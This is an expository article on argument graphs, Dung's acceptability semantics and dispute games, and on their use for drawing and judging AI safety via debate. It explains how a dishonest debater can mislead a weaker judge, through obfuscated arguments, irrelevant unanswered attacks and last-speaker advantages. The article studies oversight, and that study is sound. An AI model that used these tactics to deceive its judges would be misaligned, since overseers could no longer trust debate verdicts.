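# Argument graphs and argument maps as precedents for AI debate trees

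## Argument graphs, argument maps and AI debate

An argument graph consists of claims or arguments joined by directed links, each showing that one item counts for or against another. Lawyers have used such graphs to sort evidence, logic teachers to analyse essays, and computer scientists to make programs reason with conflicting information. Another possible use is AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two systems argue over a question, and a weaker judge decides which one wins. The claims and objections they could raise branch out into a very large structure, most of which nobody will ever read. Somebody has to choose how to write that structure down and what rule determines the winner.

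### The debate proposal

Debate belongs to a line of research called scalable oversight, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as the attempt to let a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the limits of ordinary training, in which people show a system what to do or, when they cannot do the task themselves, judge its output. Neither method works if an answer has a flaw too subtle for people to notice. The paper proposes adding a second system that looks for flaws. The second system may be wrong about a flaw, so the first can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches something a person can check. In its announcement of the work, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI compared this process to expert witnesses arguing before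 a jury.

In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

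The debates happen during training, when copies of a model debate each other and learn from the verdicts. Once trained, the model can give its answer without a debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also proposed training a model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates, so "judge" can mean a person or a model.

Irving and colleagues' running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They stop when one of them no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The scheme depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer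 could differ between settings.

Two of the rules matter for drawing a debate as a graph. First, a debater who switches to a new line of argument loses. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal with "Wait, no… Hawaii!", Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Second, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debating penalises debaters for leaving any point unanswered. The one-point rule keeps debates short, but it is a poor fit for arguments that add up many weak pieces of evidence, where losing one piece may change little. *AI safety via debate* suggests that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater overstated it. It also suggests that one side summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This was expected to work where considerations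 combine roughly by addition, but it was unclear whether it would work elsewhere.

Recent experiments usually assign debaters their sides in advance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater receives one of two opposing statements, defends it for three rounds and may not concede. In the original proposal, both debaters may choose the true answer, so neither has to lie. But in their own first experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one honest player and one liar to test whether honesty was the winning strategy.

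### Three things called a tree

Writers on debate use the word "tree" for different objects, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The game tree of a debate, like that of chess or Go, contains every way the debate could go. Each node represents everything the debaters have said so far, and each branch is a possible next statement. The leaves are finished debates, which the judge decides.

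The debate tree contains the claims, objections and replies that bear on an answer, with the answer at the root. It does not record the order in which they are made. If an answer faces two objections and each has one reply, the debate tree has five nodes. If Bob may raise the objections in either order and Alice must answer each one immediately, the game tree has nine, because every objection and reply occurs once in each order. Bluffs, repetitions and irrelevant remarks add more nodes to the game tree but none to the debate tree.

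The judge reads a single path, the transcript. In the small example, it might contain only the answer, one objection and the reply to it.

In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, distinguished the game tree from what she called the implicit argument tree. She said the two are related but slightly different. She pictured one debater with a tree of claims in mind and the other walking down it, looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent searches for a flaw and ends at a sound leaf, the judge learns something about the whole tree from that one path.

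The theoretical case for trusting one path comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need. It models the human judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Without debaters, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater supplies a piece of evidence x, H can settle the questions in the class NP, which have the form ∃x H(q, x), or "there is an x that satisfies H". If an opponent replies with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that Alice has a move that survives every answer from Bob. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters and a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount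 of memory and no limit on time.

Counting the primes below 2ⁿ shows how this works. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process for about n rounds, until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. With n = 40, the range holds about a trillion numbers, but the transcript has about forty exchanges. The judge only needs to add, subtract and run that one test.

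Irving and colleagues offered these arguments as analogies and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes optimal play on both sides, and without it a transcript is much weaker evidence. Barnes told Filan that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing debater raised the relevant criticisms. Barnes and Paul Christiano later found a problem they called obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater builds a long and complicated chain and the honest one has no short rebuttal. Theorists have kept changing the protocol since. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites revised versions from 2020, 2023 and 2025, the last of which targets obfuscated arguments.

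### Nodes, attacks and supports

The holiday debate makes a small argument graph. Put each of these claims in a box of its own:

- A: Go to Alaska.
- B: Go to Bali.
- C: Your passport will not arrive in time for Bali.
- D: Expedited passport service takes only two weeks.
- E: Bali has nicer beaches.

The boxes are the nodes. Arrows labelled "attack" run from C to B and from D to C. An attack counts against its target if the attacker stands. An arrow labelled "support" runs from E to B, since the beaches count in Bali's favour if the claim about them stands. The traveller can take only one trip, so A and B attack each other, with an arrow in each direction.

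D defeats C, so the passport objection no longer counts against Bali. Argumentation theorists call this reinstatement. E belongs to the debate tree but not to the transcript, because neither debater mentioned beaches. Irving and colleagues said explicitly that a debate should not list every relevant consideration. The drawing is not strictly a tree, because the two arrows between A and B form a loop. It becomes a tree if a single answer is at the root and every later claim responds to exactly one earlier claim. Many real disputes do not fit that shape, because one piece of evidence can bear on several claims.

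### Three traditions

Diagrams for human readers came first. Reed, Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, trace them to Richard Whately, an archbishop whose 1836 logic textbook placed an "Ultimate Conclusion" at the top, with the premises that prove it branching off below. In 1913 the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore produced much more elaborate charts for the evidence at a trial, which Goodwin (2000) reconstructs in *Wigmore's Chart Method*. One chart concerns a man named Umilian, accused of murdering a man named Jedrusik. One node is the claim that Umilian felt murderous revenge, and the node below it gives the reason, that Jedrusik had falsely accused him of planning bigamy. A triangle marks an attempt to explain this away (the wedding went ahead), and another marks the reply that the two men stayed in daily contact and the accusation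 must have rankled. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a layout that separates the facts offered from the warrant, the general rule that licenses the step to the conclusion. For example, a man's birth in Bermuda suggests that he is British because of a law on nationality, and a rebuttal lists the exceptions. People later drew diagrams with programs such as Araucaria and Rationale. Reed and Rowe, who wrote Araucaria, describe diagramming as a tool for teaching students to criticise other people's arguments and build better ones. Some maps were very large. *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (1998) describes one, intended for students, teachers and scholars, that covers the dispute over whether machines can think.

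Formal argumentation had another purpose, which was to automate reasoning with incomplete or conflicting information. Such reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn a previously reasonable conclusion. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) represented argumentation as a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them, ignoring the arguments' content. His opening example is a dispute between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with a government that does not recognise it. The second replies that the failure to recognise is mutual, which leaves neither able to claim victory. The first then adds that the other government is a terrorist one, which would excuse his own side's refusal. If the exchange ends there, he has had the last word, and Dung's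 stated goal was to explain scientifically why the last word wins. His framework has no support relation, but other researchers later added one, as described in a retrospective with the same title followed by "25 years later".

Online pro and con platforms are the youngest tradition and serve public discussion. Users map the debate themselves by posting claims and attaching reasons and objections to them or to each other's contributions. Debategraph, which dates from 2008, concentrates on public policy, and its users have included the White House and the British Foreign Office. A group of developers, mostly in Turkey, started the open-source program Argüman in 2014. By 2020 the most widely adopted system of this kind was Kialo, a commercial site where readers can also vote on the claims. Formal theorists have borrowed from such sites. The retrospective on Dung's article takes a debate about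 vaccination from one of them and reduces it to four arguments. The first two, "vaccines save lives" and "independent sources report serious side effects", attack each other. The third is medical organisations' charge that those sources are unreliable, and the fourth is the sources' charge that the organisations have conflicts of interest. These two also attack each other, and the third attacks the argument from side effects as well.

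The purpose of each tradition shaped what its graphs can do. Wigmore hoped to find the "net persuasive effect of a mixed mass of evidence" (quoted in Leclerc, Verges and Vial 2022). His charts have marks for how strongly the person drawing them believes each item, but no rule for computing the final belief from the rest. He conceded that the chart "need not show us what our belief ought to be" (cited by Goodwin). It only laid a person's actual reasoning open to inspection. Dung supplied rules of this kind, but to do so he left out the content that a juror would want to weigh.

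### What a debate judge would need

The winner of a debate drawn as a graph depends on the rule used to read the graph and on the choices someone made while drawing it. In the original telling of the holiday example, Bob's reply about expedited service puts him ahead, because it removes the passport objection and the judge already preferred Bali. In the graph, however, Alaska and Bali still attack each other equally. To give Bob the win, we have to add the judge's preference to the graph, for instance by deleting the arrow from Alaska to Bali, or adopt a rule that also counts the support from the beaches.

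The other question is whether a judge decides better with a graph than with prose. Most debate experiments have used prose. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters wrote free text, quoted evidence from a story and took questions from the judge. The paper contrasts this with the earlier physics debates of Barnes and Christiano, who imposed an explicit recursive structure to reduce the judge's effort. Barnes told Filan that she expected structured rules to work much better than two agents exchanging free text with no particular rules.

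Tim van Gelder, the philosopher behind Rationale, argues in *Free Short Course* (2009), on his website, that maps should help people deal with arguments, because arguments can be extremely complicated and good visualisations help people cope with complexity. He called this case plausible but said it needed rigorous testing. It is harder to apply to a debate judge, who sees only the path through the tree that two adversaries chose to show, while van Gelder's reader has the whole argument on the page.

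## Deciding which arguments stand

An acceptability semantics is a rule that takes an argument graph and picks out the sets of arguments a person may accept together. Argumentation theorists call each such set an extension. The four standard rules come from Dung's 1995 article, and they use only the attacks. Take an invented dispute over whether a town should close its bridge to cars:

- r: Close the bridge to cars.
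- a: Shops will lose trade.
- b: The closure will delay ambulances.
- c: A similar closure elsewhere cost no trade.
- d: Emergency vehicles keep access.
- e: The barrier opens too slowly.

Arguments a and b attack r, c attacks a, d attacks b, and e attacks d. The graph is c → a → r ← b ← d ← e.

### Dung's definitions

An abstract argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR is the set of pairs in which the first argument attacks the second. An argument may attack itself.

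A set S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S. It defends an argument A if, for every B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. The set {b, e} is admissible. The set {c, d, r} is conflict-free, and it defends r because c attacks a and d attacks b. But it is not admissible, because e attacks d and nothing in the set attacks e. A councillor who accepts c, d and r therefore has a consistent position but cannot defend d against e.

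The characteristic function F collects everything a set defends:

F(S) = {A ∈ AR : S defends A}

The four kinds of extension follow from these notions.

- A complete extension is a conflict-free set S for which F(S) = S. It contains everything it defends and nothing else.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every graph has exactly one.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that fits inside no larger admissible set. Every graph has at least one, though it may be empty.
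- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some graphs have none.

Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. Dung associates the grounded extension with a sceptical reasoner and the preferred extensions with a credulous one, who accepts as much as can be defended together.

### Computing the grounded extension

On a finite graph, the grounded extension comes from applying F to the empty set, then to each result in turn, until the result stops changing. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only the arguments that have no attackers. The table shows the computation for the bridge, with and without the objection about the barrier.

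| Step | Full graph | Without e |
|---|---|---|
| F(∅) | {c, e} | {c, d} |
| F applied again | {b, c, e} | {c, d, r} |
| F applied again | {b, c, e} | {c, d, r} |

In the full graph, b enters the set at the second step because e attacks its only attacker. Nothing in the set attacks b, so the proposal r never enters and the closure is rejected. Without e, nothing attacks d. Then d defeats the ambulance objection, c defeats the trade objection, and r is accepted.

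Labelling each argument gives the same result, using a method that goes back to Caminada's *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*. An argument is in if all its attackers are out, and out if at least one attacker is in. Otherwise it is undecided. An argument with no attackers is therefore in. For the bridge, c and e are in, so a and d are out. Then b is in, because its only attacker is out, and r is out. When a graph allows several labellings under these rules, each corresponds to a complete extension, and the grounded one leaves the most arguments undecided.

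### Why the choice of rule is idle on a tree

The set {b, c, e} is the grounded extension of the bridge graph, and it is also the only complete, only preferred and only stable extension. Dung proved that the same is true of the grounded extension in every framework he calls well-founded, meaning one with no infinite sequence of arguments in which each argument after the first attacks the one before it. In a finite graph, such a sequence would have to repeat an argument, so a finite graph is well-founded exactly when it has no cycles.

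In a well-founded graph, the grounded extension G is stable and is the only complete extension. If G were not stable, some argument A would lie outside G with nothing in G attacking it. G contains every argument it defends, so it does not defend A, which means A has an attacker B that G does not attack. B is also outside G, since nothing in G attacks A. The same reasoning then gives B an attacker that is outside G and that G does not attack, and so on forever. A well-founded graph has no infinite chain of attackers, so G is stable. Any other complete extension would contain G and at least one more argument, but G attacks every argument outside itself, so that set would not be conflict-free.

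A finite debate tree therefore doesn't require a choice among the four rules. One can mark the leaves "in" and work towards the root, accepting a claim only if every objection to it is "out". The theorem also covers graphs in which one piece of evidence attacks several claims, provided the graph has no cycles.

A tree's labelling can be written as ordinary logic. The proposal r stands if neither a nor b does. Substituting upwards from the leaves gives "r stands if and only if c stands and e does not". The arguments between r and the leaves no longer appear, so the verdict depends only on whether the leaves stand.

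A turn limit guarantees that the tree is finite. If a single line of argument went on forever, its grounded extension would be empty, and it would have two preferred extensions, one with all of one side's statements and one with all of the other's.

### Standoffs and loops

The rules can give different answers once the graph has a cycle. Suppose a supporter of the closure adds f, "the manufacturer's test shows that the barrier opens at once", while e rests on a test by the ambulance crews. Each test counts against the other, so e and f attack each other. Now c is the only argument with no attackers. It defeats a, and the computation stops there. The grounded extension is {c}, and b, d, e, f and r are all undecided.

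There are two preferred extensions, {b, c, e} and {c, d, f, r}, and both are stable. Credulous acceptance requires that at least one extension contain the argument, and sceptical acceptance requires that all of them do. Under the preferred rule, r and its attacker b are both accepted credulously but not sceptically. Dung illustrates this kind of conflict with an old puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Republican and so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist.

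Sceptical acceptance under the preferred rule can still include arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. For example, f could be replaced with two replies to e, "the barrier has a new motor and opens at once" and "the town removed the barrier last year". These replies contradict each other, but either would defeat e. Each preferred extension contains one of them and therefore also contains d and r, so r is sceptically accepted. The grounded extension is still only {c}. Argumentation theorists call this pattern floating reinstatement. It is debatable whether one should trust it, since two replies that contradict each other may both be wrong.

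Cycles of odd length cause a different problem. Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x, as when three witnesses each call the next one a liar. Accepting x requires defending it against z. Only y attacks z, but x attacks y, so x and y can't be accepted together. The same reasoning rules out accepting y or z, so the only preferred extension is empty and no stable extension exists. The shortest odd cycle is an argument that attacks itself.

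Dung thought a graph could be drawn correctly and still have no stable extension. In one of his examples, a matching problem, two people love each other and three others form a love triangle. The first two can marry happily, but the other three cannot be matched in any stable way, which he took to be a fact about the people. Stability is an awkward rule for choosing a winner, though, because a losing debater can leave the whole debate without a verdict by adding one self-attacking statement that has nothing to do with the bridge and that nothing else attacks. No set can then be stable, while the grounded extension does not change.

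Some later rules, such as CF2, treat odd cycles more permissively. CF2 divides the graph into groups of arguments that can reach one another by following attacks. Within a group, it accepts any conflict-free set that cannot be enlarged without creating a conflict, even if the set doesn't defend itself. It then removes whatever those arguments attack in other groups and continues. For the three witnesses, CF2 gives three extensions, each containing one witness. If all three witnesses attack another claim, that claim is out in every extension, whereas the preferred rule leaves it undecided.

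### An undecided root

A debate judge has to name a winner even when an argument is undecided, and the usual way to do so is to assign one side the burden of proof. In the bridge example, the conflict between the two barrier tests leaves r undecided. If the supporters of the closure have the burden, r must be in to win, so the bridge stays open to cars. If the opponents have it, r wins unless it is out, so the bridge closes. Credulous acceptance doesn't settle the debate, because both r and its attacker b are credulously accepted.

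The burden of proof naturally falls on people who propose a change, but a question with two rival answers often has no such default. In the holiday example, neither Alaska nor Bali is the status quo, and giving one debater every undecided case would affect how both argue. The favoured debater could win without refuting anything, by answering each objection with a counter-accusation that attacks it back.

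Another option is to direct the judge to where the standoff begins. In the bridge graph with f added, everything undecided depends on whether e or f is right. A judge who can compare the two barrier tests can settle r without rereading the rest of the debate. This is probably the best use a judge can make of an undecided label, but it only helps if the judge can answer the remaining question.

Designers can also prevent loops when they build the graph. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) checks facts against retrieved documents, using one model to find pairs of documents that contradict each other and another to score each document's credibility. Attacks always run from the more credible document to the less credible one, so no cycle can form and the grounded extension is also the only preferred and stable one. If two contradictory documents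 have equal scores, the method draws no attack between them, so both can be accepted even though the contradiction is unresolved.

### Two weaknesses as a winner rule

A single unanswered leaf can decide whether the argument at the top stands. In the original bridge graph, e defeats the proposal, r, even though its supporters have answered the objection about trade, and answering any number of other objections would not save it. This is sometimes right, as in the prime-counting debate, where one wrong number at the end refutes the total at the top. But a slow barrier may delay an ambulance by only ten seconds, and the graph cannot record how small that harm is. Unless the arguments carry numerical strengths, an attack either succeeds completely or has no effect.

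Letting a single unanswered objection defeat a proposal magnifies errors. Suppose a sound proposal faces fifty objections, all of them answerable, and each answer has a 2% chance of being missing or misread. If the errors are independent, the proposal survives with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Irving and colleagues' rule that refuting one point is enough to win a debate has the same effect.

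The other weakness is that a bad attack counts in full if nobody answers it. Suppose an opponent adds g, "the mayor owns a bicycle shop", as an attack on r. Nothing attacks g, so g is in and r is out, even in the version without e. In Dung's framework an argument's role depends solely on its relations to other arguments, so there is no test of whether g is a reason to keep the bridge open. The supporters can reply that the mayor's business is irrelevant, but the reply takes a turn, and a debater with many turns can make many such attacks.

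Müller (2024) points out in *Arguing with Doubt* that most semantics assume people must accept every argument that has no attackers. Informal theories of argument don't require this. In pragma-dialectics, for example, which treats an argument as a discussion meant to resolve a difference of opinion, a participant may question a claim, and the person who made it then has to defend it. Müller's own semantics allow a reader to doubt an argument that nobody has attacked. He also describes a version with a class of statements that the reader must accept unless someone attacks them.

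Doubt would let a judge ignore g, but it would also let a judge ignore e, which may be true and decisive. The verdict is again only as good as the judge's ability to tell a good objection from a bad one. That dependence is hard to avoid. If a debate has a fixed number of turns and every statement attacks the one before, the last statement has no attacker, so it is in, the one before it is out, and the labels alternate back to the root. The turn limit determines who speaks last, and that speaker wins regardless of what anyone said. To get a meaningful result, the judge has to check the last statement and reject it if it is false or irrelevant. The labelling can then carry that decision up the tree.

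### Whether people reason this way

Dung presented his theory as an account of how humans argue, and said that only convincing examples, not a formal proof, could show it was correct. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) ran experiments instead, which they reported in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. They thought examples were too weak a test, since another researcher can usually find a case with the same structure in which the rule seems wrong.

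The researchers approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person rated the conclusion of an argument A on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). They saw A alone, then with an argument B that attacks A, then with a further argument C that attacks B. In one set, A was "Mary does not limit her phone usage. Therefore, Mary has a large phone bill." B was that Mary limits her phone usage because she has a speech disorder, and C was that she is a singer and so has no speech disorder. Across six sets, average confidence in A's conclusion was 5.9 when A appeared alone, fell to 4.0 when B was added, and rose to 5.2 when C was added.

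Reinstatement happened, but people regained only about three-fifths of their lost confidence in A, whereas all four of Dung's rules restore A completely. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that seeing one objection, even a refuted one, may prompt people to think of others. Their own check of the materials points to a simpler explanation, which is that C weakened B without defeating it, so B would be expected to keep lowering confidence in A somewhat. When 18 other people rated B, adding C lowered their confidence in B's conclusion only from 5.1 to 4.1, close to the scale's midpoint, "as false as true". On either explanation, a debater facing human judges may become less convincing by raising an objection in order to answer it. Rahwan and colleagues advise that artificial agents arguing with people avoid raising such objections, even when they have a reply.

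A second experiment, with 47 people, compared ordinary reinstatement with floating reinstatement. In one problem, B claimed that Cody flies because Cody is a bird. One reply said that Cody is a rabbit, and the other said that Cody is a cat. Together, the two replies restored confidence in A about as well as a single reply did, and it made no detectable difference whether a participant preferred one of the replies. The result favours the preferred rule over the grounded rule, which leaves A undecided in such cases. It also conflicts with an informal report by the logician John Horty, who found most people suspicious of conclusions reached in this way. However, the two groups were small, so finding no difference does not show that the two kinds of reinstatement have equal effects.

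Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed the same arguments to 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students' responses and 44% of the researchers' treated the attacks that Rahwan's team had meant to be one-way as one-way. Most treated them as mutual. This is a serious problem for using a graph to decide which argument wins. If every attack in the bridge graph were mutual, every argument would have an attacker, the grounded extension would be empty, and r would be undecided with or without e. The agreement theorem applies to a debate tree only because someone has decided that a reply defeats its target and that the target does not attack the reply.

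Cramer and Guillaume then wrote new arguments, tested that readers saw the intended attacks, and gave them to 130 students in Luxembourg. The students judged each argument individually, discussed it in groups of three to five, and gave a final individual answer of accept, reject or undecided. In simple reinstatement, large majorities accepted A and C and rejected B. For floating reinstatement, the comparison concerned only the two arguments on which the rules disagree:

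| Topic of the arguments | Responses matching preferred and CF2 | Responses matching grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| Precision of a calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

The figures for news reports are lower, probably because the content of the claims, such as one that Donald Trump had shot a lion, affected people's answers. Even in simple reinstatement, where every standard rule accepts the claim, only 40% of the participants accepted it and another 40% rejected it. Another 25 students judged a set of arguments containing a three-way cycle. CF2 matched 56% of their responses on the disputed arguments, and the grounded and preferred rules matched 12%. None of the three matched the remaining 32%.

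To keep background knowledge out, Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, invented an island where some inhabitants lie about buried treasure. Every attack took the form of one islander calling another untrustworthy. The study used twelve graphs with 60 arguments in total, and each of the 61 students saw six of the graphs, drawn as diagrams next to the text. They again discussed their answers in groups before giving a final judgment. This time the grounded rule did as well as any:

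| Rule | Share of final responses it predicted |
|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% |
| Grounded | 75.0% |
| Preferred | 68.4% |

The difference between CF2 and grounded was not statistically significant. Under the grounded rule, 48 of the 60 arguments were undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" at any sign of trouble would have matched it almost perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of people compute the grounded extension. Among the 49 students whose answers were mostly coherent, 22 never gave a coherent answer that departed from the grounded rule. The other 27 did, and CF2 predicted 79.8% of their responses, against 73.1% for grounded. Cramer and Guillaume think the larger graphs and unfamiliar setting made the task harder and pushed more people towards the easy strategy of ticking "undecided". That would explain why the grounded rule had done so much worse a year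 earlier, but they had not tested the explanation. In *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, Cramer and van der Torre (2023) later proposed a new rule, SCF2, intended to satisfy formal principles while taking such experiments into account.

For debate trees, what people did where the rules agree matters more than the comparison between rules. In the island study, 86.7% of responses were coherent, meaning that they fitted the person's own answers about the attackers in ways that all the tested rules require. For example, someone who accepted an attacker also rejected its target. People can follow the logic of a labelled graph fairly well when they can see the diagram and discuss it. But the students were told to trust each islander unless they had a good reason not to, and the 2018 participants were also told to accept arguments by default. Neither study could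 therefore show whether people without such instructions give full weight to a bad objection that nobody has answered, though the lion example suggests that many would not.

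## Proving acceptance by a game between two sides

Labelling a graph from its leaves settles every argument in it, which is more than most people need. A council deciding whether to close a bridge doesn't have to settle an unrelated dispute about parking. Argumentation theorists can test a single argument with a game in which a proponent defends it and an opponent attacks it. The argument is accepted if the proponent can win however the opponent plays.

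A game also produces an explanation. In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada imagines a program that recommends a medicine to a doctor. The doctor objects that the patient is diabetic and might suffer side effects, and the program replies that recent studies found these effects minor. The doctor would learn much less from hearing that the recommendation belongs to a grounded extension.

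### Dispute trees

A dispute tree sets out a complete defence of one argument. Toni (2012), in *A generalised framework for dispute derivations in assumption-based argumentation*, defines it as follows, drawing on Dung, Mancarella and Toni (2007), in *Computing ideal sceptical argumentation*:

- The root is a proponent node that holds the argument under test.
- Each proponent node has one opponent node below it for every argument that attacks it.
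- Each opponent node has exactly one proponent node below it, holding an argument that attacks it.
- The tree has no other nodes.

The proponent must answer every attack but needs only one reply to each. In the bridge example, r is the proposal to close the bridge, and the objections about trade (a) and ambulances (b) go below it. The closure elsewhere that did not reduce trade (c) goes below a, and the claim that emergency vehicles keep access (d) goes below b. The slow barrier (e) attacks d, so it goes below d and needs a reply. Nothing in the graph attacks e, so r has no dispute tree. Without e, the tree would be complete with five nodes.

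A dispute tree may be infinite. Suppose the supporters again cite the manufacturer's test of the barrier, f, so that e and f attack each other. One branch of the tree then runs r, b, d, e, f, e, f and so on forever. Toni lists three tests that a dispute tree may pass:

| Kind of tree | Test | What it shows about the root |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | No argument appears on both sides | It is in at least one preferred extension |
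| Grounded | The tree is finite | It is in the grounded extension |
| Ideal | The tree is admissible, and no opponent argument in it has an admissible tree of its own | It is in the ideal extension, the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension |

With f in the graph, the tree for r is admissible but not grounded. It isn't ideal either, because the ambulance objection also has an admissible tree, in which e answers d and then answers f each time f comes up.

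### The game for the grounded extension

The players can explore such a tree one branch at a time. Caminada describes an early version of this procedure, the Standard Grounded Game:

- The proponent opens with the argument under test, and the players then alternate.
- Each move must attack the other player's last move.
- The proponent may not repeat an argument it has already used in the same line of play, but the opponent may.
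- A player who has no legal move loses that line.

Modgil and Caminada (2009), in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, call one line of play a dispute. When a dispute ends, a player can backtrack to an earlier move by the other side and start a new dispute from there.

In the original bridge graph, without f, the opponent can attack r with b or a. If the opponent chooses b, the dispute runs r, b, d, e. The proponent has no answer to e and no other answer to b, so the opponent wins. If the opponent chooses a, the dispute runs r, a, c. Nothing attacks c, so the proponent wins. Since r is outside the grounded extension in both cases, the proponent wins the second dispute only because the opponent picked the wrong objection.

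A won dispute is therefore not a proof. The proof is a winning strategy, which is a set of disputes, all won by the proponent, that includes a reply to every legal attack on every argument the proponent uses. For r without e, the strategy consists of the two disputes r, a, c and r, b, d. (Modgil and Caminada use "dispute tree" for the larger tree that also contains all the replies the proponent could have chosen. Their winning strategy is a part of that tree.)

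For finite graphs, an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it. This means the game is sound (a winning strategy guarantees that the argument is in the extension) and complete (every argument in the extension has a winning strategy). Prakken's *Logics for Defeasible Argumentation II* gives a version that is sound for all graphs and complete whenever each argument has finitely many attackers.

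Each dispute in a winning strategy ends with a proponent argument that nothing attacks. Working back from these arguments, as when labelling a tree from its leaves, shows that every proponent argument in the strategy is in and every opponent argument is out, which proves soundness.

To prove completeness, we number each argument in the grounded extension by the step at which it enters when we compute the extension from the empty set. An argument can enter only if arguments from earlier steps attack all its attackers. The proponent can therefore answer every attack with an argument numbered lower than its own last move. The numbers keep falling, so the proponent never repeats itself and eventually reaches an argument with no attackers.

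Caminada uses a finer numbering that also covers the defeated arguments. In the bridge graph without e, the replies c and d are numbered 1, the objections a and b are numbered 2, and r is numbered 3, which is also the length of each dispute about r. In *Winning by Numbers*, Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher prove that such numbers correspond to remoteness in combinatorial game theory, a measure of how long a game lasts when the winner tries to end it quickly and the loser tries to prolong it.

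The game is strict because the proponent may not repeat an argument. With f in the graph, the dispute can run r, b, d, e, f, and then the opponent can play e again. The proponent has already used f, so it loses. Under grounded semantics, an argument cannot help defend itself, because the extension grows only from arguments that are already secure. Prakken's version shortens the dispute by barring the proponent from replying with an argument that the opponent's last move attacks back. Modgil and Caminada explain that this does not disadvantage the proponent, since the opponent could always answer such an argument by repeating its move and win.

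### The game for credulous acceptance

To show that an argument is in at least one preferred extension, the proponent only has to show that it belongs to some position that can defend itself. Gerard Vreeswijk and Henry Prakken published a game for this in 2000, and Caminada restates its rules. The main differences from the grounded game concern repetition and backtracking:

| | Grounded game | Credulous preferred game |
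|---|---|---|
| The proponent answers | The opponent's last move | The opponent's last move |
| The opponent answers | The proponent's last move | Any earlier proponent move |
| The proponent may repeat its own moves | No | Yes |
| The opponent may repeat its own moves | Yes | No |
| The proponent loses | When it cannot move | When it cannot move, or when both sides have used the same argument |
| The opponent loses | When it cannot move | When it cannot move |

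Caminada compares this game to Socratic questioning. When the proponent accepts an argument, it commits to rejecting every argument that attacks the accepted one, and the opponent asks why it rejects each of them. If both sides use the same argument, the proponent has accepted an argument it is also committed to rejecting.

If the bridge graph includes f, the opponent might first attack r with a, and the proponent replies with c. The opponent then attacks r with b, the proponent replies with d, the opponent plays e, and the proponent plays f. Only e attacks f, and the opponent has already used it, so the proponent wins after seven moves. This agrees with the preferred extension {c, d, f, r}. But b is also credulously accepted, so the opponent could win a separate game defending b by using e. Two rival answers may therefore both pass or, under the grounded rules, both fail.

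*Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) gives an example from a database with conflicting records about a man named Victor. The proponent argues that Victor is a researcher, because he teaches a graduate course and must therefore be a full professor. The opponent points to a record of him as a teaching assistant, which no researcher can be. The proponent replies that he also teaches another course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers can't be teaching assistants either. The opponent has no further reply, but it could have defended the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant just as well, so the system concludes only that he is "possibly" a researcher.

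For ideal semantics, Caminada adds a second phase that catches cases like this. After the proponent wins, the players play a new game for each argument the proponent had to reject. If a player can also win by defending any of those arguments, the original position fails. In the bridge graph with f, a player would win the second-phase game by defending b, so the proponent's win for r would not count.

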